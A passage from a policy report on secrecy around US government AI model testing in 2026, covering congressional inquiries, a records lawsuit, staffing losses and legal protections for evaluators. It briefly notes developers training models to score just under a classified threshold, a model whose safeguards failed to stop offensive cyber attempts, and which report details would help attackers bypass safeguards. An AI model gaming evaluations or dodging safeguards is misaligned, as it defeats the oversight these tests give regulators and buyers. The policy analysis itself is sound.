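On August 3 five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, wrote about the wider secrecy to six officials, including Cairncross, Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked what standards the administration used to restrict a model, what part the center and other agencies played, and whether outside experts could help with the classified benchmarks. They also asked how officials recorded any changes they had informally told a developer to make. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

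Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on August 13 to request the specific justifications for removing the May notice and blocking the center's reports (Khanna, 2026). He set a deadline of September 1. AP's story about the questions from Congress, which ABC News carried in November, mentioned no answers.

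Khanna complained mainly that the center had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The June pause cannot fully explain this, because the center's May 1 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro had already left out its measure of CCP narratives. The center may have stopped running that test or kept the results private. Under the Action Plan, the center was to publish results only "as appropriate", so officials could do either without openly disobeying the plan.

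### The records lawsuit

The administration has also kept secret its rules for reviewing models before release. By August 1 it had finished the voluntary framework that the June order required. It briefed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the contents but reportedly did not plan to publish them, according to *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The framework applies only to closed models (those that users cannot download) that reach a classified benchmark for hacking ability. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

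Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act. According to a sworn declaration the group filed (Protect Democracy, 2026), the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau did not acknowledge the request, ONCD did not respond to an appeal, and OSTP replied that it could not accept requests sent as attachments and asked the group to paste the text into an email.

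The group sued on September 1. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argued that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products, without a legal basis or congressional oversight. "Choosing" goes further than the June order, which makes participation voluntary and rules out compulsory licensing. But that same month, Commerce had used export control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, so a company might hesitate to refuse a voluntary review.

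The lawsuit at first seemed to work. By mid-September the government had sent 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". On September 15 the group narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the names of the "trusted partners" who get models early, the legal authority for the review, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse.

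On October 30 ONCD refused to release anything more, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described as an agreement reached in September. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the index that came with the refusal:

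- The framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31, which the government withheld mainly on national security grounds.
- A seven-page draft of the executive order dated May 24, which the government cited as its record on legal authority. It withheld this draft as privileged legal advice and internal discussion, with no claim about national security.
- Another 28 records, totaling 46 pages, most of them emails telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before its release. The government claimed that these were both sensitive for national security and commercially confidential.

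The government's case for withholding information is strongest for the names of the trusted partners. If a foreign spy agency knew which organizations already had an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities, it would know where to try to steal the model. The names also came from companies' confidential customer lists.

The refusal to release any of the framework is harder to justify. The Freedom of Information Act requires an agency to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the secret parts, and ONCD claimed it could separate nothing. But the published order already contained some of the framework's basic terms, such as the 30 days of government access. A judge can read the documents privately to check the claim, though courts usually defer to the executive on national security. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the refusal by early November.

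Protect Democracy would not obtain the center's unpublished test reports even if it got everything it requested. It asked for the review framework, and within Commerce it sent its request to the export control bureau, not to NIST.

### What a report could give an attacker

Some parts of a test report would help someone misuse a model, but most of what a buyer or a member of Congress needs is in the other parts.

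| Part of the report | Value to an attacker | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that a test took place | Almost none | It shows only that the government has examined the model |
| Overall score | Small | It identifies a capable model, but developers often advertise this themselves |
| General description of the tests | Small | A reader can judge the difficulty without learning how to carry out an attack |
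| How often safeguards fail | Moderate | It shows which models are easiest to misuse |
| Exact prompts and software tools that improved the results | Large | An attacker could reuse them |
| A working way around the safeguards, or an unfixed software flaw | Very large until someone fixes it | An attacker could use it at once |
| Detailed answers about making a weapon | Very large, with no expiry | No software update can make the knowledge harmless |

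The center's publications during the pause illustrate the difference. In its joint assessment of Kimi K3, CAISI (2026) reported that the model scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 past flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading American models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 cases.

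The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert around 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The report warned that real networks are different, since this one had no active defenders and its designers had built in a route for the attack. These details would not teach a reader how to break into a computer system.

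One finding in that report was more useful to criminals than an overall score for an American model would be. The center reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations, when Moonshot was about to let anyone download the model. That finding could lead attackers to choose Kimi K3. Publishing it was still reasonable, because an attacker could have learned the same thing a day earlier by trying the model. But officials who accepted this risk for a Chinese model would have difficulty arguing that an overall score alone is too dangerous to publish for a well-guarded American one.

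One better argument for secrecy than the general danger of scores is that publishing them could help reveal the classified threshold for covering a model. Suppose a model scoring 1200 on a public scale is exempt and one scoring 1260 is covered. Anyone who knew this could place the threshold between the two numbers, and a developer could train its next model to score just below it. This is a good reason to hide the classified scores, but it applies much less to the center's unclassified tests, which may use different tasks, as long as nobody announces which models are covered.

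Publishing high scores for an unreleased model could also encourage foreign governments to steal it. And details that are harmless on their own can sometimes reveal a secret when combined, which is why intelligence agencies often withhold more than seems necessary. Both concerns are strongest before launch, because afterward the developer publishes its own scores and thousands of customers can test the model.

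Most of these dangers therefore warrant delaying publication or removing certain passages. People who find software flaws commonly give the maker about 90 days to fix them before publishing the details. If the center had reported a flaw on June 9, the day the *Journal* revealed the pause, that period would have ended on September 7. Biological findings may need to stay secret permanently, but the center could state how a model compared with human experts without printing the model's answers.

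The reported reason for the pause, that agencies were still carrying out the June order, has also weakened. The agencies finished the framework at the end of July. The order dealt only with cyber abilities, so it could not explain a halt in reports on biological or chemical risks. The center is also still responsible for leading "unclassified evaluations", according to its mission page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. Officials need not publish unclassified results, but they cannot simply cite classification as the reason for withholding them.

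### What Britain publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute tests many of the same American models and publishes much more of its work. In December 2026 it released results on the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

UK AISI has also described its tests in a report on trends in frontier AI. They include sets of narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty and simulated networks for testing longer attacks. The institute published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and announced it would test Kimi K3 in the same way.

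The British institute can be this open because its ministers have chosen to let it publish, not because it has stronger legal protection. Much like the American center, it belongs to a government department, answers to a minister and depends on companies to let it test unreleased models.

Transformer found a similar difference in the safety documents that companies publish with their models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both listed several weaknesses that the British institute had discovered, but none from the American center. The center may have found fewer, or it may have reported its findings privately without receiving credit. Outsiders cannot tell which, because its reports on these models are unpublished.

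Withholding American test results also does less to protect security because some British findings are public. Anyone, including a foreign government, can read in the developers' documents about weaknesses that the British institute found in American models. To keep such results secret, the US government would also have to persuade the British government and the developers not to publish them.

### Who loses when results stay secret

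Buyers lose an independent check on the sellers. A bank considering a Chinese model for an AI agent may find a CAISI report on it. In its July summary on GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026) reported that the model seemed to resist hijacking better than other Chinese models it had tested, but blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than the American models used for comparison. The bank can find no current government report of this kind devoted to an American model, although it is more likely to buy an American model than a Chinese one.

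Secrecy intended to protect American AI could also help its competitors. The five senators warned that if customers thought the government could restrict American models under secret rules, some would choose Chinese models that seemed more predictable.

When the center does not publish test results, other researchers cannot check them for mistakes. The center's report on Kimi K3 refers readers to its earlier reports for details of how it combines scores, so each published report makes later ones easier to check. If the center changed its method in an unpublished evaluation and made an error, statisticians outside the government could not point it out, and the center might repeat it for years.

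Congress loses evidence it needs for its own decisions. In his letter, for example, Khanna used the published assessment of Kimi K3 to question Lutnick about the model's weak safeguards. No member could ask an equally specific question about an American model that the center had tested in secret. Officials can brief members privately, but members have trouble using those briefings in public debate. Appropriators are also considering a large budget increase for the center while seeing only part of what it produces.

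A developer's claims are hardest to check before a launch, when outsiders have no access to the model. In the report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an independent test put the model much further behind the American leaders than DeepSeek's own figures did. An American developer could similarly exaggerate how well its safeguards work. The center might discover this, but if the government didn't publish the finding, customers would still have to rely on the company's claims.

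Some companies gain from this arrangement. The largest developers have had briefings on the review framework, and their trusted partners can use new models early. A smaller competitor may know neither the rules nor who the partners are. Developers with poor test results also benefit when the results aren't published, while those with good results lose a chance to prove how well their models did.

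### The hurricane statement of 2019

Commerce officials have interfered with a scientific agency's public information before, at NOAA, the department's ocean and weather agency, which includes the National Weather Service. On September 1, 2019, as Hurricane Dorian approached the United States, President Trump tweeted that Alabama was among the states likely to be hit harder than expected. About 20 minutes later, the Weather Service's office in Birmingham, Alabama, announced that the storm would not affect the state. The forecasters later said they had been answering calls from worried residents and had not known the alarm came from the president.

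The forecast was right, and Dorian stayed far to the east. Trump continued to defend his warning and on September 4 displayed a map on which someone had extended the forecast into Alabama with a black marker. Two days later, in an unsigned statement, NOAA criticized the Birmingham office for speaking "in absolute terms" that did not match the best forecasts of the time. Some earlier forecast maps had given a small part of Alabama a slight chance of tropical-storm winds. "No impacts" was therefore a little too definite, but this was a poor reason to rebuke forecasters five days after they had correctly reassured the public.

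Commerce's inspector general traced the statement to the White House. Mick Mulvaney, the acting chief of staff, had written to Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross that the Weather Service seemed to have contradicted the president on purpose, and that Trump wanted a correction or an explanation. Ross and his aides then pressed NOAA's leaders overnight for a statement. The *New York Times* reported that Ross had threatened to fire senior NOAA officials, which the department denied. The inspector general concluded in 2020 that Commerce had led a flawed process, and warned that the rebuke could make forecasters more hesitant about public safety messages. She also complained that the department was holding up her report by claiming unspecified parts were privileged.

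NOAA commissioned a separate inquiry from the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent organization that advises government. Its panel found that Neil Jacobs, NOAA's acting head, and Julie Kay Roberts, a senior communications official, had violated the agency's scientific integrity policy. They had let the statement go out without giving the Birmingham forecasters a chance to contribute. The panel judged that they had acted intentionally, knowingly or in reckless disregard of the policy.

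Neither of them received a penalty. NOAA's policy did not cover the officials at Commerce and the White House who had demanded the statement. In 2025 Trump nominated Jacobs to run NOAA permanently, and the Senate confirmed him that October.

The case is a clearer example of political interference than the center's pause. The inspector general had the emails, and the aim was to protect the president from embarrassment. No comparable emails about the pause have become public. Press reports based on unnamed sources suggest a plausible security reason for it, although the administration has not publicly stated one.

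But this kind of interference would be much harder to detect at the center. Weather Service offices issue forecasts without asking Washington, so the forecasters in Birmingham corrected the record before anyone could stop them. NOAA's leaders could only contradict them afterward, and the public could compare the two statements. The center's evaluators cannot publish without permission. If an official blocks one of their reports, the public may never learn that it existed.

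## Loss of technical staff and its measured effects

A few dozen people do the center's technical work, so departures could remove much of its ability to test models even if its budget and mission stayed the same. Staff may leave because of political pressure, but they may also leave for better pay elsewhere.

### The size of the staff

The center's budget gives a rough idea of its size. The Institute for Progress, a science and innovation policy think tank, assumed that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, based on a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and NIST's internal costs. It added 10 percent for other overhead, then another 18 percent for contractors and computing, for a total of about $456,000 per employee. The think tank put the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. That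 would pay for about 33 people, or 22 without the loan. The real number could be higher, because some staff earn less and other agencies can lend people.

These employees have to cover cyber, biological and chemical risks as well as foreign models and technical standards, so each subject may have only a handful of specialists. Their work is also hard to hand over. An evaluator has to find the tools and instructions that bring out a model's full ability, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to learn whether it really solved a problem, guessed until it succeeded, or failed because the question was faulty. A new employee needs time to learn to make these judgments.

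In October 2026, Reuters reported a plan to move three senior officials, almost a tenth of the 33 staff, to the White House. They might still supervise tests from there, but they would have less time for the evaluators if they also had White House duties.

Developers also have to trust the people who test their models. In June 2026, Commerce restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models for about two weeks. According to Mitchell, Anthropic said at the time that the center's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The company had reason to cite the researchers only if others considered them competent. If those researchers left, the testing agreements would remain in force. But the agreements are voluntary, so a company that doubted the new testers' skill or discretion could give them less access.

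The security agencies that took the lead on cyber testing in 2026 would have trouble lending replacements. CISA had already lost about a third of its staff, and the administration had forced out nearly all its senior career officials, the Brennan Center reported. The NSA avoided steep cuts but went through a political purge of its leadership in 2025.

### Pay, hiring rules and the freedom to publish

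AI companies offer far higher pay than the federal government. The figures below come from the Institute for Progress, the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* and the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. The company figures include stock and bonuses. The dollar amounts are based on reading the federation's "cap" as the top of the ordinary federal pay scale.

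| Position | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| Top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, 2025 | $195,200 |
| Top of the higher federal scales | About $250,000 |
| New PhD at an AI company | Often twice the ordinary cap, or about $390,000 |
| Senior researcher at an AI company | Five times the cap or more, or at least $976,000 |

NIST can pay some senior scientists more than the ordinary cap, but not nearly enough to close the pay gap. Hiring is also slow, and some researchers own shares in AI companies, which creates conflicts of interest. These problems existed under President Biden too, and think tanks with very different politics describe them in similar terms. The America First Policy Institute, which former Trump officials founded, complains that the center has neither a statute nor proper funding.

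The administration has acknowledged the problem. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, told the House Science Committee that the government needed to attract talented people for "tours of duty" in model testing, and that this would take resources. Short tours would bring in people who know the latest models, but if all 33 employees served two-year terms, about 16 would leave every year. Some employees might also hesitate to criticize a company they hoped to work for next.

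The Federation of American Scientists noted that many senior people in industry cannot choose their own subjects or publish freely, and that some have looked for university jobs at much lower salaries to regain that freedom. A government laboratory could attract them for the same reason, so the center's pause in public reports removed one of its few advantages as an employer. This may be the most plausible way for a political decision to reduce the center's staff without anyone being fired, although no study has measured it.

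Britain's experience suggests that low pay alone need not keep a testing body small. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute advertised technical salaries of up to about £145,000, close to the ordinary American cap at that year's exchange rates. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the institute's staff at roughly 100. One of them, a Harvard-educated computer scientist named Davies, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* says the institute grew "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in two years, which may count people whom The Star left out. The institute's larger budget explains much of this growth. It can also hire almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to UK AISI, while American agencies generally have to fill permanent civil service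 jobs with citizens.

The Federation of American Scientists proposed avoiding the federal rules by having the Commerce Department sponsor a laboratory run by an outside organization, as the California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The staff would not be civil servants, so the laboratory could pay more competitively and a Secretary could not fire them directly. But recent laboratories of this kind took about 18 months to set up, and they still rely on federal money. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory laid off about 550 people in October 2025.

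### The job cuts of 2025

In February 2025, a month into President Trump's second term, the center stood to lose most of its staff. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the administration was targeting the AI Safety Institute, as the center was then called, in its mass firings of probationary employees. Probationary employees, mostly people in their first year of a federal job, have little protection against dismissal. People at NIST were preparing to lose 497 jobs, according to *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum.

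That was about 15 percent of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The AI Safety Institute could have lost a much larger share because most of its staff had been there for less than a year (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*). A rule that applies to all new employees can therefore remove most of a new office's staff even if nobody targeted that office.

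Some evidence suggested that the administration thought little of the institute. The administration had not invited institute staff to that month's AI summit in Paris, where Vice President Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". But the firings extended across the government, and another new NIST program, which subsidized semiconductor factories, was just as vulnerable to them. Howard Lutnick, the incoming Commerce Secretary, had also praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing.

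The cuts that followed were much smaller than staff had feared. NIST dismissed about 70 probationary employees in early March. A federal judge ordered Commerce and other departments to reinstate the probationary workers they had fired, but an appeals court lifted the order in April. In June, Lutnick renamed the institute and changed its mission, but kept it inside NIST.

NIST itself was short of permanent leaders by then. Its director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, a private body. NIST's slides for a June meeting of its outside advisers listed eight senior officials, seven of them acting, including the director, the chief financial officer and the chief counsel (NIST, 2025). An acting official may do the job well but is in a weaker position to resist a Secretary or make long-term promises to staff.

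The February threat of a mass firing may have led some staff to leave the institute, even though the firing never happened. For several weeks, researchers with offers from industry did not know whether their jobs would last. The number who accepted an offer for that reason is unknown.

The wider losses are better documented. In January 2026 *Science* published *U.S. government has lost more than 10,000 STEM Ph.D.s since Trump took office*, an analysis of federal personnel records. It found that 10,109 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left federal jobs in 2025, about 14 percent of those employed at the end of 2024. At the 14 research agencies examined most closely, departures outnumbered hires by 11 to one. Most of those who left retired or resigned rather than losing their jobs in formal layoffs. The analysis did not measure the effect on research,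 and an average across large agencies is weak evidence about the center, which kept recruiting. Smith's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the center invited AI experts to express interest in working there. That June NIST created a staff page for one of the center's research scientists (*Jodi Casabianca*, NIST, 2026).

### Departures from Kelly to Christiano

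Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, announced her departure in February 2025, about two weeks before news of the planned firings. Kelly wrote at the time that no other group in the government could match the institute's technical skill. The leadership team that the U.S. Department of Commerce named in 2024, and called "the best in their fields", did not last long. Elham Tabassi, the first chief technology officer, moved to the Brookings Institution, and Rob Reich, a senior adviser, returned to Stanford University. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the center "has experienced departures" but did not say how many.

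Kelly's exit needs no special explanation, because leaders who work closely with one administration often leave with it. Reich was a professor on a temporary assignment that was always going to end. About 6 percent of federal employees leave in a typical year, so a staff of 33 would normally lose about two people, and probably more in a field with so many outside offers. Three or four departures in a year would not by themselves show that people were leaving because of politics.

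*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu, 2023) matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. It found that political appointees left in large numbers when the other party took over the presidency, but found no such cycle among civil servants. A wave of resignations by the center's career scientists after January 2025 would therefore have been unusual. However, many of the center's staff were new and had plenty of other options, unlike the typical civil servant in the study.

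Paul Christiano was the most prominent technical expert to take another role. On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and its safety and security committee. The foundation said he was still a senior technical adviser at the center, while Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) referred to that job in the past tense. According to the foundation, Christiano would stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, so the center had lost one of its best-known evaluators even if he was still on its staff.

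In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that AI could soon escape human control, and put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. He joined the board because he thought the company could reduce that risk "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He did not mention the center, and nothing in the statement suggests that political pressure drove him out. He may have expected more influence on a company's board than at a testing body that had to ask permission to publish, but that is a guess.

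Politics is the most likely cause in only one case, that of Collin Burns, who was to have been director until the White House reportedly objected. For the technical staff, the evidence fits several explanations. The center's output is also inconclusive. It was still issuing technical guidance late in the year, and NIST is taking comments on its latest draft until February 22, 2027, so it had clearly not lost all its capacity. But it may have been finishing projects that former staff started, and outsiders cannot see which tests it never began.

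### The Economic Research Service

The Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service (ERS) offers better evidence of what happens when an expert agency loses much of its staff at once. Its economists study farm incomes, food prices, trade and nutrition programs. In August 2018 Agriculture Secretary Sonny Perdue announced that he would move most of them out of Washington, along with most employees of the department's research grant agency, the National Institute of Food and Agriculture. Perdue said the move would help the agencies recruit and keep staff, bring them closer to farmers, and save money. The department later estimated the savings at about $300 million over 15 years.

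Critics suspected that the administration wanted to weaken ERS because it disliked the agency's findings. ERS research on food stamps and on how tax changes affected farmers had not always suited the administration's case. In a speech in August 2019, Mick Mulvaney, then acting White House chief of staff, said it was nearly impossible to fire federal workers, but that many would quit if told to leave Washington. He called this "a wonderful way to sort of streamline government". The remark shows that at least one senior official welcomed the departures, but it does not prove that Perdue planned them.

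The department chose Kansas City in June 2019 and gave employees about a month to decide. Of the 171 ERS employees it told to move, 72 had accepted by the July deadline, and 99, or 58 percent, had refused or not replied. Some who had accepted later left. That autumn, ERS had to delay dozens of studies.

In April 2022, GAO found that the department's economic analysis of the move had left out important costs, including those of losing staff and disrupting work, so the promised savings may have been unreliable. In December 2022, in *Agency Relocations*, GAO compared staffing and output before and after the move. ERS had produced fewer of its key reports, and the grant agency had taken longer to process grants. Two years after the move, both agencies had largely recovered in size and productivity, but most of their employees were new and had less experience there than their predecessors. The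 share of Black employees had also fallen.

GAO could not compare the relocated agencies with a similar one that stayed in Washington, and the pandemic began about six months after the move, so some of the disruption may have had other causes. Report counts also don't measure quality, since a new economist can produce as many papers as their predecessor and still make mistakes that a veteran would have caught.

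The ERS case probably understates the danger to the AI center. ERS was founded in 1961 and had long-running data series and written methods that new staff could take over. Universities also train agricultural economists every year, and few of them could expect to earn several times a government salary elsewhere. The AI center is three years old and competes for staff with some of the best-paying employers in the world. A two-year recovery would hurt it more, because AI changes so quickly. The center published its tests of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and by December 2026 several newer generations of models had replaced o1.

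ERS is a poor guide in another respect, because its staff left mostly over having to choose between moving their families about a thousand miles and losing their jobs. The White House plan would have the center's senior officials report to a different office in Washington, which is a much smaller burden and should cause fewer resignations.

### Appointees, career staff and performance

Political leaders can also affect an agency's work through the managers they choose. In *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, David Lewis (2007) compared 614 federal programs run by 245 bureau chiefs under President George W. Bush. Some chiefs were political appointees and others were career civil servants. The White House budget office had graded each program from 0 to 100 using a questionnaire on its purpose, planning, management and results (half the grade).

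Programs under appointees scored about five or six points lower than those under career managers, even after Lewis allowed for differences in the programs' type, size and policy area. The appointees had more education and more varied careers on average, but neither was linked to better scores. Career managers had spent longer in their bureaus and stayed longer in their jobs, both of which were linked to better scores.

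The grades depended partly on the judgment of budget examiners who worked for the president. Any bias might be expected to favor the president's appointees, which would make the true gap larger. Appointees may also have received harder or more controversial programs in ways that Lewis could not fully measure. The questionnaire assessed whether a program was well run, not whether its staff reported findings honestly, so an agency with clear goals and orderly accounts could score well while its managers suppressed an awkward study.

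If managers do better because they have spent longer in the job, the AI center is at a disadvantage, because Chris Fall stayed for three months and the acting director also runs NIST. But the gap of five or six points is an average over hundreds of programs, so it cannot predict how one director will do in an office of a few dozen people.

George Krause, David Lewis and James Douglas (2006) used a more objective measure in *Political Appointments, Civil Service Systems, and Bureaucratic Competence*. They compared state governments' revenue forecasts for fiscal years 1987 to 2002 with the money that actually came in. Forecasts were more accurate in agencies that had an appointed head and staff hired on merit, or the reverse, than in agencies that chose both the same way. One explanation is that appointees question habits that career staff no longer notice, while career staff resist forecasts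 that merely suit the governor.

The center has roughly this mix, with a director chosen by the Secretary and a technical staff. The study therefore gives no reason to exclude political appointees from the center. It is better evidence against letting a Secretary also choose the technical experts, as two of the 2026 bills would allow. The comparison has a serious limit, though, because a state forecaster learns the size of an error within a year or so. If the center wrongly reports that a model cannot help with a weapon, nobody may find out until someone has used the weapon.

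Neither study isolates the effect of turnover itself. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, by Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco (2022), came closer by comparing Brazilian towns where the mayor's party had narrowly lost an election with towns where it had narrowly won. Such towns are otherwise much alike, and which party won was close to chance. Where a new party took over, it replaced more of the staff in municipal schools, and pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. The effect is small, and teaching is very different from testing AI, but the study's design makes it more likely that the political change caused the lower scores.

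Performance can also suffer when nobody leaves. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu found that cost overruns on federal contracts were about 8 percent higher when the purchasing officer managing the contract and the president belonged to different parties. They compared the same officers under different presidents, so differences in skill cannot explain the result, and they thought lower morale was the most likely cause. At the AI center, a discouraged evaluator might stop after ten attempts to get a model to complete an attack when the eleventh would have worked.

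## Legal protections and how far they hold

### The case for political control

Supporters of presidential control think an independent AI testing center is undemocratic, however good its scientists are, because voters can remove a president who handles AI badly but not the center's staff. If the center exaggerates a danger and hospitals get a useful medical model a year late, none of its evaluators will face an election. Chief Justice John Roberts adopted this argument about accountability in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), citing James Madison's "chain of dependence" from the lowest officials to the president and from the president to the public. In *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, the Pacific Legal Foundation complains that officials in independent agencies set policy and brought cases with "no meaningful check on their power".

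Experts also have their own interests. A laboratory that finds more danger can ask for a larger budget. Evaluators may hope to work for a company they test, or may have spent years among people who already believe that AI will cause a catastrophe. Many of their choices also depend on values. If a test shows that a model raises a novice's chance of completing one step toward a biological weapon from 5 to 8 percent, someone must still judge whether that is enough to delay a release.

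In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole modeled when a society does better with officials it cannot vote out. Elected officials may do what is popular instead of what they know to be right. Officials with secure jobs follow their own judgment, which is a problem if they want different things from the public. Maskin and Tirole found that secure officials are most useful for technical decisions, where voters know little and are slow to learn whether a decision was right. AI testing fits that description. But Maskin and Tirole would leave the most important decisions to elected officials, which suggests that experts should measure the danger and politicians should decide what to do about it.

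The accountability argument is therefore a good argument for letting a president choose what the center studies and how to act on its findings, but a weak one for letting a president hide or change those findings, because voters cannot judge how a president handled a danger they never heard about. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", but a president who suppresses a test result also conceals faults.

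### For-cause protection and commissions

For-cause protection lets a president or Secretary remove an official only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty. Congress has mostly given it to members of commissions, who serve fixed, overlapping terms so that no president can replace them all at once. The legal basis was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), over policy differences. The Supreme Court held that the president needed a cause, because the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial.

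Trump tested that precedent in March 2025 by firing the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for him 6–3. It found that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and that the president must be able to remove anyone who does this. The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

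The ruling leaves some room for exceptions:

- **The Federal Reserve.** The Court protected the central bank's governors the same day in *Trump v. Cook*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says the Court upheld their for-cause protection because of the bank's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, stressed a narrower point, that the administration had not let the governor it fired argue her case.
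- **Specialized courts.** The justices left open whether Congress can protect judges on bodies such as the Tax Court.
- **Offices without executive power.** The Court did not define executive power and accepted that some offices may have none.
- **Lower-ranking officers.** The Court did not directly address officials whom a department head appoints and supervises.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, predicted "chaos" as lower courts tried to apply these exceptions.

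The exception for offices without executive power might cover an independent AI testing agency. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court said that Congress could give purely investigative and informative work to officials whom the president had not appointed. An agency that tested models by agreement and published the results would do mostly this kind of work. The argument would weaken if the agency could also license auditors, block a release or compel companies to submit models, because it would then look much more like the FTC. Congress would then have to choose between protecting the agency's leaders from removal and giving the agency authority over companies.

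The current center would have a harder time claiming this exception. It belongs to the Commerce Department and represents the United States abroad, which is ordinary executive work. Congress would probably have to move the center's testing to a separate body. The Brennan Center pointed out in mid-June that only Congress could create and fund an independent testing authority, and two weeks later *Slaughter* narrowed Congress's options.

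For the center's director, the exception for lower-ranking officers is more promising. The Supreme Court has twice allowed Congress to restrict their removal, in *United States v. Perkins* (1886) and *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). Congress could let the Secretary of Commerce appoint the director but allow dismissal only for a good reason. The president would keep some control because he or she could still fire the Secretary at will. None of the pending bills includes this rule, and courts might strike it down by extending *Slaughter*.

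Even a valid rule would protect the director more than the center's work. A Secretary could take away the center's staff or order it to stop publishing without removing the director. If the director disobeyed, the Secretary could call that a cause for removal. The law would therefore also have to let the director decide whether to publish.

Congress can still use procedure to slow a president down. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority, before a commission acts. The National Transportation Safety Board already has such a quorum rule. It investigates crashes and recommends changes without regulating, so it is a plausible model for an AI testing commission. But a president can stop a commission's work by leaving its seats empty, and voting rules that make it harder to suppress an alarming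 report make it just as hard to approve one.

### Civil service rules

Most of the center's technical staff would count as ordinary employees, not officers. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 protects career employees who have finished probation. An agency can remove them only for "such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service" and must first give notice and let them respond. They can then appeal the removal to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

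The Trump administration says the president's constitutional powers can override these rules. In July 2025 the Justice Department fired Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor for nearly ten years, in an email that cited Article II of the Constitution and gave no other reason. Comey sued, saying the department had fired her because her father, the former FBI director James Comey, opposed Trump.

Furman (2026) ruled on October 26 in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* that Maurene Comey's dismissal was unlawful. The judge held that Congress may generally limit the removal of lower-ranking officers who report to someone the president can fire. The same reasoning would support a rule that the center's director can be fired only for cause. The Justice Department plans to appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ defends Maurene Comey's firing; Judge Furman rules it unlawful* (2026).

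Other courts may disagree. In June the full Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the board's decisions, agreed to hear a case about immigration judges who were fired in the same way and lost before the board. Panels of three judges decide most appeals (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). *Career Civil Servants Are Being Fired for Any Reason or No Reason* (Candela, 2026) called the case perhaps the most important for federal employees since Congress created the merit system in 1883. Candela's organization supports the fired employees.

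Members of the appeals board were protected from removal without cause, but *Slaughter* put that protection in doubt, and for about half of 2025 the board had too few members to decide cases. An evaluator who won an appeal after two years might return to an office where the staff no longer remembered the disputed report.

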